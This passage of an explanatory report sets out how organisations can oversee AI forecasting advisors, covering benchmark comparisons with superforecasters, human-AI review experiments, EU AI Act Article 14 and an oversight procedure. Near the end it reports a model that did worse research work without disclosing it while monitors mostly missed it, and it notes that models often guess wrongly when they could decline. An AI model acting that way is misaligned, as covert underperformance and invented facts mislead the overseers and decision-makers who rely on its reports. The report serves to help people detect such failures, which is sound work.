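In *Brown*, this would have required someone to write down why the buoy could wait until January, and forecasters could have challenged the decision. In L'Aquila, one person would have been in charge of the public message and would have had to check it against the experts' conclusions before giving an interview. The table shows one way a weather service could divide the work. A smaller organisation could give several steps to one person.

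| Step | Owner | Record to keep | Power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Head of the observing network | Faults, repair decisions and reasons for delay | Order a repair or a substitute instrument |
| Quality control and starting state | Senior duty meteorologist | Original data, flags and manual changes | Exclude or restore data and rerun the model |
| Model built by the agency | Head of model development | Training data, tuning choices and test results | Retrain the model or return to an earlier version |
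| Model built by a company | The company's release manager, with a named counterpart at the agency | Version used, changes and notice given | The company repairs the model; the agency can stop using it |
| Statistical correction | Head of forecast calibration | Output before and after correction | Recalibrate the correction or switch it off |
| Issued forecast | Duty forecaster | Guidance available, any override and the reason for it | Change the forecast or issue a new one |
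| Public message | Head of warnings | Exact wording, time and supporting evidence | Publicly correct a misleading statement |
| Verification | Scoring team that does not report to the forecasters | Scores for every stage, including failed forecasts | Require a review of any step |
| Whole system | Director of the agency | Known faults and decisions to accept them | Suspend a model, move money to repairs or order an inquiry |

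## Overseeing an AI advisor that makes forecasts

An AI advisor is an AI system whose forecasts or recommendations people use to make decisions. Companies now sell advisors that forecast events such as elections, price changes and new regulations, using the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A weather service runs the same forecasting steps every day, so it can make someone responsible for each one. But a manager who asks an AI advisor about next year's flood losses may not know which model produced the answer, what sources it used or how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

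### How a language model differs from a weather model

A language model can answer almost any question in ordinary words, whereas a weather model takes in fixed kinds of data and produces the same quantities every time. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a 7% chance after five. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and 50 years of failed work on vaccines.

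According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the AI forecasting test ForecastBench, a leading system from Cassi AI splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

This breadth makes an advisor hard to score. A weather service can score the same kind of forecast every day, but an advisor might answer 500 questions on 500 subjects. Good average accuracy on elections and share prices is weak evidence that its flood forecasts are accurate. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, found no good evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised models. They cite one test in which removing the language model from several forecasting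 programs left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Language models are more useful when the important information is in text, such as a report of an outbreak that has not yet affected the case counts.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that a language model also gives an argument for its answer, which helps to persuade decision-makers. A good argument can persuade them even when the forecast is wrong. Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent explanation may not match how the system reached its conclusion.

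Many AI advisors have no public track record, unlike weather services, which publish their scores. Some companies enter their systems in tournaments, but the questions there differ from the ones their clients ask. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the company Mantic gives a large American firm likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. Outsiders can't score such forecasts unless somebody publishes them.

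### Accuracy against crowds and experts

The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and they overtook ordinary crowds earlier. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median public forecast had fallen in a year from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench.

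In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best systems. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

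Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters more directly with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Both teams forecast the same questions at about the same time, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. The score depends on the ratio of the probability the bots gave to what happened to the probability the professionals gave it, and is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio. The table uses results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its last column converts each score back into the ratio.

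| Season | Bots' score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | About 11% smaller |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | About 9% smaller |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | About 16% smaller |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | About 18% smaller |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | About 1% smaller |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About 0.3% smaller |

The summer 2026 gap between the professional and bot teams could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), but that does not prove the teams are equal. For the spring 2026 gap, Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to 2.4 over 99 questions, so the professionals could still have had a useful lead. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so adding weak forecasters to a good team made it worse.

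The ForecastBench result has two weaknesses. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems later answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difference. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using the 2024 forecasts as a fixed baseline, though Good Judgment sells human forecasting and has an interest in the answer. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

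The other weakness is that half the questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants can see the platform's current probability. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared entrants' forecasts with that probability. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, but with so many tests, two such results could arise by chance. An organisation that already has a good forecast should therefore check whether an advisor improves on it.

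The Metaculus comparison avoids both problems and still shows a very small gap, so I think the claim of rough parity is sound for short-range questions. The forecaster de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people but now considers them close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how many infections there will be if schools close. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the institute tested them around November 2025. Experts at the institute expected the systems to have improved since then, but still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

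Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Officials tend to close schools when an epidemic is already bad, so places that close schools may have more infections even if closing them helps. The institute is studying this problem with a strategy game because researchers can replay the game with one decision changed and see what difference it makes.

### Experiments on people working with AI

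In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on the people's result by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, working together reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. The systems in those experiments are old, but the results suggest that adding a human reviewer to a more accurate AI advisor could reduce accuracy.

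Blending in a weaker forecast can improve a stronger one if their errors differ enough, as with hurricane forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

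The best of four language models scored 0.0946, about 25% worse than the existing forecasts at 0.0757. But a program that combined the models with those forecasts, using weights from earlier results, scored 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone. The language models got about 20% of the weight on questions where few people had traded or forecast, and only 3% where many had. On 78 weather questions, the models added almost nothing to the statistical forecast.

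The test also showed why forecasts should be independent. When the language model could see the existing forecast, the value it added fell by about half. The test used older models without web search, and the forecasts were hindcasts, made after the events had happened. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) ran a pilot experiment with live questions from a prediction market. Teams of three worked without AI or with one of four language models, and each person then entered a forecast. Ming afterwards grouped the people who had AI by which of three working styles they had used. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

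| Forecaster | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |

The success of the nine people who used the best-scoring style is not enough to conclude that others should learn it. Nobody assigned the styles, and these nine also scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well anyway. The nine people who instead checked a prior guess did worse than the score of 25 they would have received by always saying 50%.

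Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't does not depend on this sorting. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than the people alone and much worse than the AI alone. This fits the 2024 pattern. However, people on the same team discussed their forecasts, so there were fewer independent results than people.

### When human review helps

People do not have to review every case. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 sentences written by a language model were accurate. The AI system judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of the 50 judgments that matched that answer.

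The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among those who judged the same sentence reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

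The gain follows from a short formula. Let q be the share of cases sent to people, h the people's accuracy on those cases and a the AI's accuracy on the same cases:

gain in overall accuracy = q × (h − a)

Here q is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, so the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points. People help whenever h is greater than a on the cases they receive, even if they are worse overall. If each review takes time or money, the difference has to be large enough to justify it. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so they probably overstate it slightly.

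In many organisations a reviewer sees the AI's answer and decides whether to change it. Suppose the reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. Then:

gain per reviewed case = (1 − a) × c − a × s

This is positive only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). The required ratio rises quickly as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy on the reviewed cases | Required ratio of c to s |
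|---|---|
| 60.5% | 1.5 |
| 87.7% | 7.1 |
| 95% | 19 |

A reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones has a correction-to-spoiling ratio of 4. That reviewer would raise accuracy by almost 10 percentage points on the low-confidence cases but lower it by almost 4 points on the full set of cases.

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they are shown. Jain and colleagues found that showing people only the AI's search results and selected quotations helped on the low-confidence cases and raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong, a form of automation bias. Once participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made participants less accurate. An organisation therefore has to repeat such tests as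 its reviewers and its AI system change.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show why it is hard to choose which cases to send to a person. The ideal rule sends a case to a person when the person is more likely than the AI to be right, but whatever applies the rule cannot fully identify those cases when the person uses information it lacks. A hydrologist who has just phoned a dam operator may be able to improve a flood forecast even when the AI is very confident in it. Reviewers should therefore be able to pick cases themselves, as well as receive those in which the AI has low confidence.

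Low confidence is also harder to interpret in forecasting than in fact-checking. A sentence in a fact-checking test is already true or false, so low confidence suggests that more research would help, but a forecast of 50% may be the best anyone can do. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, language models' stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when they would beat the existing forecast. The models' past results were a better guide. An organisation should send people the kinds of question on which they have beaten the advisor before.

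For yes-or-no decisions, a simpler method needs no measure of confidence. In Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = hm + h × [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

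If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the method is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The method beats the AI alone only if m/(1 − m) is less than (h/(1 − h))², where m is the AI's accuracy and h is each person's. With people at 70%, the AI's accuracy must be below about 84%. Above that, the second person reverses too many correct answers. Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing datasets, two of them about geopolitical forecasting. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the human majority vote and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions.

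### Green's objection to human oversight rules

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that the evidence showed people could not do what the policies expected of them, such as noticing when an algorithm was wrong. In his view, the policies therefore made things worse, because they made faulty algorithms seem safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who was supposed to catch the errors.

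Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that a person overseeing an AI system may be there to explain a decision, treat someone with dignity or keep the system going when it breaks down, as well as to correct errors. A reviewer who fails to improve accuracy may still be worth having for one of these other reasons. But the law should state which role the person has, because each requires different training and powers.

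In another reply the same year, Johann Laux accepted that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He suggested designing institutions on that assumption, for example by having several people decide and by making their work open to challenge. This is close to Green's proposal, since both rely less on a single reviewer.

The experiment by Jain and colleagues partly answers Green's objection, because human review improved a system that was more accurate than the reviewers. The review worked because the researchers had measured where people were better than the system. If an agency requires a signature on every forecast but hasn't run such a test, Green's objection still applies. Its reviewers may spoil good forecasts more often than they correct bad ones, while the signature makes the system look safer.

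### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

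These duties cover only some forecasts. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime, and serving as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. The list does not mention public weather forecasts, epidemic forecasts or general questions about world events. But an organisation that adapts a general chatbot for a listed use can become its provider in law and take on the provider's duties.

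The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later dates would give organisations time to test their oversight before the law requires it.

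Article 14 goes further than requiring someone to approve each decision, because the system must give that person a real chance to understand and stop it. But Article 14 does not require evidence that reviewers catch more errors than they cause. Reviewers with clear explanations and a stop button could still make the results worse, so Green's main objection would apply to such a system too.

### Errors that a reviewer may miss

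A language model may guess at a missing fact and use the guess in its argument. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer wrongly when they could have declined. In October 2026, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 12% of all questions, the same as a model that knows 40% and guesses on 20% of the rest. The rate still shows a reviewer how little reassurance to take from the lack of a warning. The firm tests models on facts rather than forecasts, but forecasts depend on facts. If an advisor invents last year's peak river level, its argument about this year's flood can be logical and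 still reach the wrong conclusion.

A reviewer should look up the two or three facts that matter most to a forecast instead of judging how well the argument reads. Changing one of those facts and rerunning the forecast is also useful. If the advisor's stated reason for a forecast is the river level, but entering a much higher level leaves the probability the same, that reason probably had little effect on the forecast.

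Poor work can be even harder to detect than a false statement. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some research tasks without disclosing it, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. A reviewer who reads one forecast at a time is unlikely to notice that the model stopped searching too early, but scores over many forecasts can reveal a drop in quality even if nobody knows its cause.

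### An oversight procedure

An organisation can oversee an advisor with six steps.

1. Register each question before asking it, with exact wording, a deadline and the source that will settle it. Keep the questions the advisor declined to answer too, so that nobody can select the successes later.
2. Choose some questions at random, perhaps one in five, and have a person forecast them before seeing the advisor's answer.
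3. Save the advisor's forecast with its reasons, sources, date and model version. Save a baseline at the same time.
4. Log every override, with the forecast before and after it and the fact that justified it.
5. Score the baseline, the advisor, the independent person and the final forecast on the same questions.
6. Decide in advance which results will end or limit the advisor's use.

The baseline should be the best forecast the organisation could have had without the advisor, such as a market price, an official outlook or the event's past frequency.

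Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a public example of such a record. It shows forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, along with the companies' reasons for their forecasts and the status of each question.

Suppose an organisation has followed these steps and gets the following Brier scores on 200 questions where a person also forecast independently.

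| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.180 |
| Person, before seeing the advisor | 0.165 |
| Advisor | 0.150 |
| Final forecast, after overrides | 0.155 |
| Simple average of person and advisor | 0.140 |

The advisor is better than the baseline, but the overrides made its forecasts slightly worse. The person's independent forecasts are still useful, because averaging them with the advisor's gives the best score. Without them, the organisation might have concluded that people had nothing to add. It should therefore collect both forecasts separately, combine them by a fixed rule, and reserve overrides for when someone knows a specific fact that the advisor lacks.

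A rule for withdrawing trust has to allow for chance. Suppose the advisor's Brier score is really 0.01 worse than the baseline's, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.10/√n. A difference of 0.01 therefore reaches two standard errors only after 400 questions, or about a year and a half at five questions a week.

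By then the company will probably have replaced the model. The Metaculus scores show how quickly a record can go out of date, although in that case the change was an improvement. When it can, the organisation should run the old and new versions side by side on new questions, and it should treat the new version as provisional. Testing the new version on old questions is faster, but it may have learned the outcomes in training.

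The rule therefore needs immediate triggers as well as a statistical test. An organisation could suspend the advisor immediately if it cites a source that does not exist, or if the company changes the model without notice. It could also review the scores after every 100 questions and stop using the advisor for any subject on which it is more than two standard errors worse than the baseline. Each review of a subject would wrongly reject an advisor exactly as good as the baseline about 2.5% of the time, so the chance of a wrong rejection over four reviews could be up to 10%. That risk is tolerable if the fallback is a good baseline.

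Overseers should score an advisor separately on each subject that has enough questions, because its errors may share a cause. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. One miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction are a reason to stop relying on an advisor for that subject.

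### Long-range advice

The scoring steps do not work for a forecast about 2040, because its outcome will come too late to guide anyone. The organisation cannot tell whether overriding the advisor helped, or use a score to decide when to stop trusting it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past long-range forecasts usually had no suitable baseline for comparison, that many were too vague for anyone to decide later whether they had come true, and that forecasters often had weak incentives to be accurate.

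Registering the question, saving the reasons and keeping independent human forecasts still work. Precise wording will eventually let somebody score the forecast. A large disagreement between the person and the advisor shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. As with climate projections, the organisation has to rely partly on other evidence about the method.

An overseer can check whether the advisor's answers are consistent. For example, the advisor should not give a higher probability that the number of colds will halve by 2035 than that it will halve by 2040, and it should give about the same answer when a question is reworded. These checks can help identify a bad advisor, but passing them doesn't show that an advisor is good, because consistent answers may all be wrong.

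The organisation can also register short-term questions about steps towards the distant outcome, such as whether a cold vaccine will enter a large clinical trial by 2028. If the advisor keeps getting these wrong, it is probably wrong about something that matters for 2040. Even if it gets them right, it may still be wrong about what happens after the trials, such as how many people will accept a vaccine for a mild illness.

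Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal test in which researchers would remove all knowledge of recent decades from an AI system and ask it to forecast them. Researchers could score its long-range forecasts immediately, but the system would have learned from much less data than current ones, so its score might not apply to today's advisors.

Until better tests exist, the organisation can limit how much depends on a long-range forecast. A charity that disagrees with the 7% forecast and wants to fund work on colds could release the money in stages, each tied to one of the registered steps. If its own forecast proves too optimistic, the charity can stop before spending the full amount.
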